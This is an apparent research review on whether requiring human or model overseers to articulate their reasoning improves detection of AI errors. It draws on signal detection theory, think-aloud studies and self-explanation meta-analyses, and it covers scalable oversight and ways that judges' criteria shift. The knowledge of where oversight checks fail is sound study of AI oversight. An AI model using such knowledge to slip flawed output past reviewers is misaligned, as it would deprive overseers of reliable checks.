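# Does Requiring Overseers to Articulate Their Reasoning Improve Detection of Model Errors?

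## What does it mean to require articulation, and how would we know it helped?

Organisations that use AI often have an overseer, either a person or another AI model, check the system's output before anyone relies on it. An articulation requirement is a rule that the overseer must put their reasoning into words before, with or after the verdict. The hope is that an overseer who has to explain why an answer is right may notice that it isn't. But the rule also takes time, suggests that something may be wrong and gives the overseer a position to defend, any of which could change what the overseer flags.

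Suppose a language model has written a page on meiosis for a biology course, and a reviewer has to approve or reject it. The page is correct except for one sentence, which says that DNA is copied in prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA earlier, in the S phase of interphase. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports this same error in the narration of a teaching video. All 12 expert raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who put a doubt into words, commenting that they lacked the domain knowledge to judge the point.

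### Overseers and scalable oversight

Human overseers include doctors who review AI diagnoses and engineers who review AI-generated code. A language model that does the same job is called a model judge. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve the outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

AI output becomes harder for unaided people to evaluate as systems grow more capable. Methods for supervising such output are called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper also raises the concern that the volume of AI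 output may overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand.

Proposed methods of this kind include having a model critique an answer, having two models debate it, and training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most of these methods ultimately aim to help a judge, either a person or a trusted model, identify errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current protocols mostly break a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single human can judge each one clearly and correctly. Articulation would improve these protocols if it made the individual judgements more accurate, but if it only made overseers warier, it would add false alarms to the judgements that every protocol relies on.

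### Five things called "articulating"

Researchers use the word for activities that differ in content, timing and audience.

| Form | What the overseer puts into words | When | Mainly for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Thoughts as they occur, with no attempt to explain them | During the check | A researcher who records them |
| Self-explanation | Why each step holds, including inferences that the output leaves out | During the check | The overseer |
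| Justification | Reasons for the verdict | With the verdict or after it | A supervisor, auditor or user |
| Structured checklist | Answers to fixed questions | Before the verdict | The overseer, and whoever keeps the form |
| Critique | Specific flaws in the output | Before the verdict or in place of it | The output's author or another overseer |

On the meiosis page, a reviewer who thinks aloud might say "prophase, DNA copied, chromosomes condense" and read on. Self-explanation would push the same reviewer to ask why a cell would copy its DNA while the chromosomes are already condensing, which could expose the error. A checklist helps only if its designer thought to include a line about the order of events. A justification for approving the page can be as thin as "clear and accurate". A critique presupposes a flaw, which is useful if the page has one but a nuisance otherwise.

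Timing matters because overseers who write their reasons before reaching a verdict can still be influenced by them, while those who write them afterwards can only defend the verdict or retract it. It also matters which verdicts need reasons. If overseers must explain rejections but can approve with a click, objecting takes more work, and one would expect fewer objections. When a model writes the critique and a human reviewer only reads it, the human hasn't articulated any reasoning, so that arrangement provides only indirect evidence about the requirement.

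Articulation can also benefit people other than the overseer. Bodkin and colleagues want AI developers' staff to explain AI-written research work to independent auditors, without AI assistance. The auditors would grade the staff, and a failing grade would pause the work. This gives the auditor evidence that some responsible human understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to understand their work better if they know they may be audited, but class this as a secondary benefit. Such evidence can be worth having even if producing it never helped anyone spot a mistake. Whether articulation improves detection is a separate question about the overseer's own judgement.

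### Two ways to be wrong

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as failing to correct an incorrect AI prediction and underreliance as failing to accept a correct one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Overreliance is more common in experiments, and most interest in articulation comes from the wish to reduce it.

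An intervention can reduce overreliance in an unhelpful way. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", which are interventions meant to make people think harder, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. These made people rely less on incorrect predictions, but also less on correct ones. If the experiment had counted only the errors people caught, the interventions would have looked like a success.

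Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates the two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight. It uses two rates. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. A third figure, precision, is the share of flagged outputs that are flawed.

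The theory pictures each output as leaving the overseer with some impression of wrongness. Impressions of flawed outputs and of sound ones form two overlapping bell curves, and the overseer flags whatever lies beyond a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With z standing for the function that converts a share into standard deviations (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1), the formulas are:

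d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A high c means that the overseer flags something only when very suspicious, and a negative c means that the overseer flags readily. Some papers, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), score acceptance of advice instead, so a negative c in those papers means that the person accepts advice readily.

### An invented example

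Say an overseer reviews 100 outputs, 10 of them flawed, first with bare verdicts and then, on a comparable batch, with written reasons.

| | Verdict only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| False alarms, of 90 | 9 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 36% | 28% |
| Verdicts correct, of 100 | 86 | 79 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.37 |
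| c | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The share of errors caught rose from 50% to 70%, but d′ rose only slightly, from 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 to 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37. Nearly all the change is in the criterion. An overseer whose sensitivity stayed at 1.28 but who grew suspicious enough to reach a 20% false alarm rate would catch about 67% of the errors. Suspicion alone therefore accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points gained.

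The overseer catches two more flaws but raises nine more false alarms. The change is still worthwhile if missing a flaw does more than four and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, as it often might in medicine. But an organisation could get most of the same effect by telling its reviewers to be stricter, without requiring them to write anything.

The example is also too small to prove much. One more catch, eight instead of seven, would have raised d′ to 1.68. A serious trial needs many flawed outputs as well as many sound ones, and researchers usually create the flawed ones by planting flaws. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists some subtle enough to use, such as changing a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× in a paper's abstract or introduction but not in its results. Planting flaws also affects precision, which depends on how common flaws are. If half the outputs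 were flawed, precision for the overseer with written reasons would be 78% instead of 28%, with the same catch and false alarm rates.

The invented baseline is close to how real reviewers perform. Dong and colleagues replaced some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones, and their experts caught 44% of these at a 10% false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

Criterion shifts of this kind also appear in real data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five model judges review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the recommending assistant had supposedly made. When the judges could not tell which restaurant each piece of evidence described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one, and accuracy fell from 80%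 to 70%. Over the same range, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. This does not test articulation, because the judges read the accounts but did not write them. Detection also had no room to improve, because the decisive evidence was always in view and the judges caught practically every error throughout. Still, the result is clear evidence that the words around a verdict can change how often an overseer objects without much changing its ability to tell good from bad.

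People show a similar pattern. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 participants whether sets of words contained a given theme. An AI recommendation lowered the amount of evidence that people needed before saying yes, and neither their accuracy nor their sensitivity differed significantly from those of people without AI help. (A hit in that experiment is finding the theme, and has nothing to do with catching the AI out.)

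An overseer can also reject a flawed output for a bad reason. In the tests by Recchia and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, judged solutions to graduate-level science questions. It flagged 96% of the flawed solutions and 62% of the correct ones, but identified the actual first error in only 53% of the flawed ones. Chen and colleagues call a catch that names the true flaw a right-reason hit. To compare groups on this measure, researchers would have to ask all participants to point to the flaw, including those who gave only verdicts. They would have to wait until all the verdicts were final, because otherwise the control group would start composing reasons too.

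### What else could explain an improvement

Even a real rise in d′ would not show that putting reasons into words was what helped, because anyone who has to write a paragraph also spends longer with the output. One control group could look at each output for as long as the writers do, with a timer that blocks an early verdict, although people can stop paying attention while they wait. Another could write something of equal length that evaluates nothing, which is the control that Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) suggest in *Think Before You Accept* after their own trial of written justification with students. However, even a neutral summary of the output involves some self-explanation. It is also unclear whether more time helps. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds on average when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they simply received one,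 and the difference in sensitivity between conditions was not significant.

Requiring articulation often also makes reviewers decide on items one at a time. A reviewer who could previously approve a whole list of AI suggestions with one click now has to consider each one, because each needs its own reason. The control for this is a group that accepts or rejects every item separately but writes nothing.

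Suspicion is harder to remove, because asking for reasons may itself make reviewers suspect that some outputs are bad. A control group should therefore be told explicitly that some outputs contain errors, but not asked for reasons. Warnings can affect some people and not others. Partway through their project, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians evaluating a model's medical answers that the model did badly on that set of questions. One clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' pooled results did not change. The comparison was not randomised, and the questions before and after the warning were different. The model was also wrong on about 80% of the questions by design, so a reviewer who trusted it less had a good chance of scoring higher without getting better at spotting flaws.

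Written reasons usually have a reader, so people may check harder because they expect to be held accountable for what they wrote. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. To isolate this effect, one group could give verdicts without reasons, under their own names, knowing that a supervisor will review them. Another group could write reasons that nobody will read. If this second group does as well as people whose reasons are read, having an audience doesn't explain the benefit.

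Running all of these groups at once would be expensive. A researcher who only wants to know whether writing reasons adds anything can use a single control group whose members decide item by item, take as long as the writers, receive the same warning and expect the same review, but never write a reason. Separate groups are needed only if this group does as well as the writers and the researcher wants to know which of the shared conditions was responsible.

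## Does thinking aloud change how well people perform?

Thinking aloud is the least demanding form of articulation, because overseers only have to say their thoughts as they occur. Psychologists have long recorded people doing this to study how they solve problems. The method works only if talking doesn't change the thinking, so researchers have tested many times whether it does. They have mostly found that people who think aloud take longer but perform about as well as those who work in silence. In some studies, though, thinking aloud improved performance, and in others it made performance worse. Very few of the tests involved looking for errors.

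### What people can say without changing their thinking

The standard theory of thinking aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They distinguish long-term memory, which is large but slow to search, from short-term memory, which holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might hold "45", "7" and a carried 3, and then the partial product 315, before arriving at 765. The person can report these items because they are attending to them. They can't report how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because long-term memory supplied the answer without any intermediate steps. For the same reason, people can report little about how they perform highly practised skills.

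Ericsson and Simon then sort verbal reports into three levels, according to how much work the speaker has to do to produce them.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | Muttering the steps of a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Finds words for thoughts that are not verbal | Naming the shapes in a picture | Slower, otherwise unchanged |
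| 3 | Explains, selects, or describes things that would otherwise go unattended | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | Performance may change |

The predictions depend on whether talking brings anything new into short-term memory. Describing a picture takes time because the person has to find the words, but their attention stays on the picture. Someone who has to give a reason often doesn't have one in mind, so they must retrieve or invent it, and the new thought can affect what they do next.

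People asked to think aloud tend to drift into explaining their thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, because many people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves to a listener. Someone who is only thinking aloud produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Explaining requires connected speech that another person can follow, and Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly strategies, which mostly improve their performance.

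### Evidence for the theory

Ericsson and Simon describe an early test by Karpf (1973) in which participants had to discover which single feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the letters in each pair. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who stayed silent, but took about 50% longer.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people who verbalised with people who did not. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, report that in 47 of these studies, with 1,995 participants, people only had to think aloud, which lengthened the task but had no effect on performance. The 12 of those studies that imposed time limits gave the same result as the other 35. They also report that in another 27 studies, with 875 participants, people had to explain themselves as well, and their performance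 changed. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report that explaining improved performance.

The size of that improvement is less certain. Hertzum and Holmegaard write that whether participants verbalised accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in the explanation studies. That would be a correlation of about 0.49, which is surprisingly large for a change of instructions. If the original figure was a correlation of 0.24, verbalisation would account for only about 6% of the variation.

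Some older experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, help to show what it is about explaining that matters. Gagné and Smith (1962) required some participants to state a reason for each move. They solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others, and then did better on a harder puzzle. The experimenters had the impression that these participants also took longer over each move, so extra time could have been responsible. Wilder and Harvey (1971) therefore added a group whom they firmly told to think of reasons without saying them. This group did as well as the people who spoke their reasons, both groups used fewer moves than a control group, and all three took about the same time. In this puzzle at least, the benefit came from having to find a reason, and neither speaking nor extra time was necessary. (Prompts for self-explanation try to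 exploit the same effect.)

Giving reasons can also worsen performance when the situation changes while the person is speaking. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a study by Dickson and colleagues (2000) in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who voiced reasons for their actions performed worse than those who stayed silent. Those who thought aloud without having to give reasons performed in between, and did not differ reliably from either group.

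### Exceptions

An average effect of zero could hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) looked for such differences by giving 24 students four different tasks. Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that two of the tasks were safe to combine with thinking aloud. It implied more risk for mental addition, because it fills short-term memory, and for Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of figures, because they have to turn the figures into words.

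| Task | Predicted risk | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Seconds per correct answer, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | Low | +20 points | 33.8 and 41.2 |
| Anagrams | Low | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | High | −14 points | 14.8 and 15.9 |
| Raven's matrices | High | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 |

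People's worse performance on addition fits the theory, since Ericsson and Simon had warned about tasks with a heavy memory load, but their better performance on gambles does not. A typical problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, and the right choice was the one with the higher expected payoff (here the second, at $2.32 against $2.21). The multiplication is tedious and easy to skimp on. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have done it more carefully because they knew someone would hear their mistakes. If so, the gain came from having an audience, and a reviewer's manager could get the same effect without asking the reviewer to think aloud.

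Another result suggests the same thing. Some students worked silently and recounted their thoughts after each problem, and their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as that of students who talked throughout. Talking can't have affected answers they had already given, but expecting to report their thoughts could have. However, the samples are small. Most of the accuracy figures, including all those in the table, come from six students solving 45 problems each.

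The effect of thinking aloud may also depend on age. Double and Birney describe an experiment by Fox and Charness (2010) in which plain thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks: learning word pairs, comparing cubes and mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no support for this idea when they tested it. An effect of that size would be very useful if it extended to reviewing, but so far it has been found only in older adults on one test.

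Other studies have found that thinking aloud lowers performance. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that in work by Gilhooly and colleagues (2010), people who verbalised solved fewer spatial problems but as many verbal ones, which may be a case of verbal overshadowing. Ali and Peebles (2013) report a more worrying result for document review in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. They asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables. The graphs stayed in view, so memory load should not have been a problem, and the information was easy to put into words. Yet students who thought aloud interpreted fewer graphs correctly than students who studied them silently and then said what they had understood (p = 0.005).

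The silent students had the advantage of composing their answer before giving it. To check whether this mattered, Ali and Peebles had one group think aloud and then summarise. They had another group think aloud alone, in case the experimenter's presence was distracting. Both groups scored closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one. But each group had only 15 students, and Ali and Peebles report a significant difference only between the silent and ordinary think-aloud groups.

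A much larger experiment is also consistent with a small loss in performance. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. On the same problems, silent players succeeded 53% of the time and players who thought aloud succeeded 49% of the time (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also raised the average time by about 6%, from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds. The two groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that they solved them in much the same way.

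The comparison has less statistical power than its total sample size would normally provide. Although 640 people thought aloud, at most 96 of them worked on the three problem sets, out of 20, that the 60 silent players saw. Wurgaft and colleagues also discarded about a fifth of the think-aloud trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant, but they had no equivalent way to screen out inattentive silent players. The experiment can't show whether a four-point difference is real.

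The exceptions don't give a reliable rule for predicting which tasks people will perform worse on when they think aloud. Russo and colleagues advised researchers to include a silent control group every time instead of relying on the theory, and later results support that advice.

### What a listener gains

In usability testing, thinking aloud can help evaluators find problems without helping users complete their tasks. An evaluator watches people use a product, such as a website, and notes where the design causes them difficulty. *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* summarises Sauro and Lewis's own comparisons of silent and think-aloud sessions. Evaluators who watched 153 videos found 36–50% more problems in the sessions where users thought aloud. In most of ten studies, thinking aloud had a negligible effect on how many tasks users completed, and two larger differences,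 of 24 and 23 points, went in opposite directions. Successful attempts took about 20% longer when users thought aloud.

Think-aloud sessions probably revealed more problems because a user who says they can't find the delivery charge tells the evaluator what is wrong, while a silent pause is hard to interpret. Some of the additional problems could be false alarms, since there is no definitive list of usability problems to check them against. Agreement between pairs of evaluators was higher for think-aloud sessions (41% against 34%), which is mildly reassuring because we would expect it to fall if most of the extra problems were false alarms. The two groups of users may also have differed. In four of Sauro and Lewis's online studies, half of the people asked to think aloud dropped out, compared with 19% of those who only had to share their screens. The talk also included more than pure thinking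 aloud, as 27% of the remarks in the coded sessions were explanations.

In AI oversight, the reviewer who narrates corresponds to the user, and a second overseer who hears or reads the narration corresponds to the evaluator. One *EduPanel* expert voiced a doubt about the meiosis error. This did not improve that expert's own verdict, but a colleague who knew more biology could have followed up the doubt. An organisation loses this advantage if it records narration but nobody listens to it.

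### Looking for errors while talking

This evidence suggests that reviewers asked only to narrate their thinking would take longer, perhaps by 6% to 50%, with about the same catch rate and false alarm rate. A few studies have measured detection directly, although none involved reviewing AI output.

*Prospects and Pitfalls in Combining Eye-Tracking Data and Verbal Reports* (Helle, 2017) describes the closest test, by Littlefair and colleagues (2012). Seven people examined 30 chest X-rays, half of which contained an artificial nodule, once in silence and once while thinking aloud. They located only about half of the nodules correctly, so they had room to improve. When they thought aloud, their catch rate and false alarm rate were no different, but they were slower and less confident. This is what Ericsson and Simon would predict. But with seven people and 15 nodules, there were only 105 chances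 to catch a nodule in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Helle also describes a more encouraging result. Radiologists who find one abnormality tend to miss others in the same image, which is called satisfaction of search. In an earlier experiment, adding an artificial lesion to an X-ray had made readers report fewer of the genuine ones. When Berbaum and colleagues (2000) had readers think aloud, the effect disappeared. A similar remedy would be useful for reviewers who stop looking after they find one mistake in a document. However, the readers also had to point to where they were looking and name the structures and features they were searching for. Helle suspects that these instructions changed how they searched, so the improvement may have come from a more systematic search rather than from thinking aloud.

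Narration can harm performance when people have to react quickly. Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, found that people who gave a running commentary during a driving hazard test responded to hazards later than people who took it in silence. In a second experiment they were also less accurate, even when they kept their commentary short. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the hazards just as soon as the silent group. The result doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, who had classed this kind of commentary at their third level because drivers must pick out hazards to report. The result matters less for reviewing a document, where the overseer can stop to talk, than for watching an AI agent work in real time.

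The clearest improvement came from reading aloud, which is different from thinking aloud. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment by Cushing and Bodner (2022) in which people proofread much better when they read the text aloud than when they read silently. Even after finishing, the participants rated the two methods as equally good. Reading aloud may help because it makes people attend to every word. That should expose a missing word or a misspelling, but not the error in the meiosis sentence, which sounds fine when read aloud.

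## Does self-explanation help people notice errors?

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, people did better when they had to find a reason for each move, whether or not they said it aloud. Self-explanation applies the same idea to reading. Educational psychologists have studied it for decades and have good evidence that it helps people learn. There is much less evidence that it helps them catch errors. Students usually explain material they know is right or that a teacher has already marked as wrong, while an overseer has to work out whether the material is right.

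### What good learners do

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1989 experiment in which eight college students studied three worked examples from a physics textbook. Worked examples list the steps of a solution but rarely justify them. One step, for instance, is to treat a knot as the body on which the forces act, with no reason given. The four students who later solved the most problems (82% correct on average) had volunteered about 15 explanations per example, compared with about three for the other four students (46% correct).

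More capable students may just explain more, so Chi and her colleagues next tested whether prompting people to explain would help. They gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system, with each sentence on its own sheet. Fourteen students had to explain what each sentence meant, and at 22 points an experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice. The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points from a test before reading to one afterwards, and the others improved by 22. On the hardest questions, which required inferences that the passage didn't spell out, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended up with a fully correct model of how blood circulates, compared with two of the nine unprompted students who hadn't started with one.

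The second reading was meant to make the study times roughly equal, but the prompted students still spent 2 hours 5 minutes with the passage on average, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others. Some of the benefit could have come from the extra hour.

Chi and colleagues think explaining works because it makes people build new knowledge and connect it to what they already know, a little at a time. Small steps give readers many chances to notice a conflict between the text and their own beliefs. Before reading, one student thought blood travels directly from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that oxygenated blood returns to the heart, he explained that it must go back there to be pumped again, and so corrected his mistake.

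The students were detecting errors in their own understanding rather than in the text. About a quarter of their explanations were wrong, apparently without harming their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences, which were always correct, gave the students a chance to discover their mistakes. An overseer can't assume that later sentences will be correct. If the text is wrong and the reader is right, noticing and resolving a conflict in the same way could lead the reader to give up a true belief.

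Whether self-explanation helps people notice errors probably depends on how they explain. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, an analysis of the 1989 data, traces the students' explanations to two general sources. Students sometimes deduced a step from a principle they had read earlier in the chapter. A reviewer who does this is checking the step, because a false step won't follow from the principle. At other times students generalised from the step to a new rule. That is a good way to learn from a reliable textbook, but it assumes the step is correct, which is what a reviewer is supposed to check.

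### How large the benefit is

Many experiments have since compared students who are prompted to explain with students who aren't. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 69 such comparisons, with 5,917 participants, that Bisra and four colleagues published in 2018. The average effect was g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65).

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.55 means that the prompted group scored 5.5 points higher on average. The average prompted student would then outscore about 71% of the unprompted ones. Although g and d′ are both measured in standard deviations, a g of 0.55 doesn't mean that d′ would rise by 0.55, because a test score doesn't measure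 how well someone detects flaws.

The effect varied with what the students had to explain.

| What the prompt asked for | g | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a concept in the material | 0.87 | 13 |
| A part of the material, such as the last paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Reasons for someone else's choice or decision | 0.43 | 8 |
| Reasons for one's own choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| One's own planning or performance ("metacognitive" prompts) | 0.19 (not significant) | 3 |

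An articulation requirement usually asks for reasons for a verdict, or for an account of why the system's answer is right. Prompts of those kinds had about half the effect of prompts about concepts. The table is only weak evidence that reviewers should explain the subject matter rather than their verdicts, because the prompts also differed in the subjects, students and tests involved. Among the types shown, only the difference between conceptual and metacognitive prompts stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bisra also excluded studies in which people explained something to another person, so the analysis doesn't cover justifications written for a supervisor.

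The choice of control group mattered too. Prompted students did much better than students who got no additional explanation (g = 0.67), but their advantage was smaller over students who were given a ready-made explanation (g = 0.35) or used some other study technique (g = 0.30). So a good part of the overall effect may come from working actively with the material rather than from explaining it in particular.

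Extra study time is harder to rule out as an explanation. The effect size (g) was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the explaining group took measurably longer, and 0.41 in the five where the groups took about the same time. This difference wasn't significant, and 47 of the 69 comparisons lacked the data needed to classify them. Explaining probably helps even when study time is equal, but five comparisons are too few to show by how much.

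Bisra's own experiment gives a more practical reason for optimism. She assigned 126 people to read a passage with generic prompts to explain, prompts that named specific content, or no prompts. The group with generic prompts did best on short-answer questions, although the groups wrote down about the same amount when asked to recall the passage. Nobody knows in advance where an AI system's mistake will be, so a rule for reviewers would normally have to rely on generic prompts.

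Results in mathematics are somewhat weaker. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) combined 26 published experiments and separated three outcomes: carrying out a procedure, understanding the concepts behind it, and adapting it to new kinds of problem.

| Outcome | Effect on the same day | Effect after a week to a month |
|---|---|---|
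| Procedures | 0.28 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Adapting procedures | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The weak results after a delay matter little for an overseer who judges an output right after reading it, but they would matter if an organisation hoped that writing explanations would gradually make its staff better reviewers.

The shortage of evidence from classrooms is more worrying. Only seven of the experiments took place in classrooms, and their average effects on procedures (0.38) and concepts (0.15) weren't significant. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues point out that people may try harder to give a reasonable explanation when an experimenter is watching them closely in a laboratory. A reviewer working through dozens of outputs in an afternoon is more like a student doing homework, and may not try as hard without someone watching.

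About half of the experiments supported students by training them beforehand to explain or by giving them a structure, such as a partly written explanation to complete or a list to choose from. The effect on conceptual understanding was about two-thirds of a standard deviation larger in these experiments, but the support didn't reliably improve the other two outcomes. Some of the largest effects came from Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), who trained undergraduates to explain each line of a mathematical proof using earlier lines and their own knowledge. Understanding improved by about one standard deviation in two laboratory experiments and by 0.41 in a classroom. Reading a proof line by line is very close to what a careful reviewer does. But Hodds and colleagues tested whether students understood the proofs, and students can understand a valid proof without being able to spot errors in others.

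### From learning to catching errors

Both meta-analyses have the same gap. Bisra sorted outcomes into categories such as recall, inference, problem solving and transfer, but had no category for finding mistakes. People who understand a subject better will surely notice more errors in it in the long run, since experts catch things that novices miss. But that concerns what people know after studying correct material, while an overseer has to judge material that may be incorrect, often while still working out what it means.

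A few of Rittle-Johnson's own experiments come closer to measuring detection. Their tests of conceptual knowledge included items where children judged whether number sentences such as 8 = 2 + 6 were true or false. Many young children think the equals sign means "work out the total", so they may reject this correct sentence, which is a false alarm. If explaining corrects the misconception, it should also improve these judgements.

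In three of the four experiments that Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe, prompts to explain brought no additional gain in conceptual knowledge. In two of those three, the children had already had a lesson on what the equals sign means, which may have left the prompts with little to add. The fourth experiment found a gain over children who solved the same problems without explaining, but the gain shrank when the comparison group spent the extra time on more practice problems. The tests mixed true-or-false items with other questions, such as defining the equals sign, so these results can't be converted into a catch rate and a false alarm rate.

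Other researchers have had students explain mistakes. In Siegler (2002), children who explained why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong solved more unfamiliar problems than children who explained only the right ones. Booth and colleagues (2013) found that algebra students who explained incorrect worked examples came to understand the concepts better than students who explained only correct ones. *To err is human to explain and correct is divine* reports a larger experiment, with more than 100 students in each group. Students who worked through interactive examples containing errors did significantly better on a delayed test than those who solved problems, although both groups received feedback on their answers. The experiment can't isolate the effect of explaining, because explaining wasn't the only difference between the groups' activities.

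These results are encouraging for teachers, but they don't cover the hardest part of an overseer's job, which is determining whether anything is wrong. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend that students explain information known to be correct and common errors known to be incorrect. Explaining a known error is much easier than checking whether there is one, and a reviewer wouldn't be needed if the errors were already known.

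Some researchers have considered error detection as a cause of learning. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students code with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. They hypothesised that people learn more from such examples the more accurately they find and fix the errors. Große and Renkl (2007) reached a compatible result when they taught probability with a mixture of right and wrong solutions. Only learners who already knew enough about the subject benefited from the wrong ones. This is a concern for scalable oversight, where the overseer often knows less than the system that produced the answer.

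Two studies suggest that explaining unconfirmed claims may not help people and can even make their reasoning worse. In an experiment by Siegler (1995), described by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, five-year-olds who explained the correct answer after attempting each problem improved substantially. Children who explained their own answer before learning whether it was right did no better than children who explained nothing. Their answers were often wrong, so they spent the time justifying mistakes. In Kuhn and Katz (2009), students who had explained causal claims later defended such claims by describing how the cause might work, and ignored data on whether cause and effect actually occurred together.

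An overseer who has to explain why an AI system's answer is correct is in a similar position. If a false claim is plausible enough to need checking, people can usually come up with an explanation for it. For self-explanation to help, the instruction should probably ask whether each step follows, and from what, without assuming that it does. None of these experiments compared the two wordings on the same flawed material, though doing so would be cheap and useful.

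### When explaining hides the exception

Explaining may also direct attention to the wrong place. According to one philosophical account, a good explanation shows that a fact is an instance of a broad pattern. If so, people who try to explain things will look for patterns and may neglect whatever doesn't fit. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested this in two experiments.

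In one experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle's description included a unique colour, a feature suited to a cold or warm climate (such as treads, or use on safaris) and three irrelevant details. People guessed the category, saw the right answer and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. Half had to explain aloud why it might belong to that category, while the others only had to think aloud. They repeated the set until they got all ten right or had gone through it 15 times.

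For some participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For the rest, the pattern was misleading: two of the ten vehicles in every round had the wrong climate feature, so participants could get everything right only by memorising the colours. Explainers learned slightly faster with the reliable pattern, though the difference wasn't significant, and more slowly with the misleading one (d = 0.38, an effect size much like g). 52% of explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Explainers also remembered the climate features better and the colours worse.

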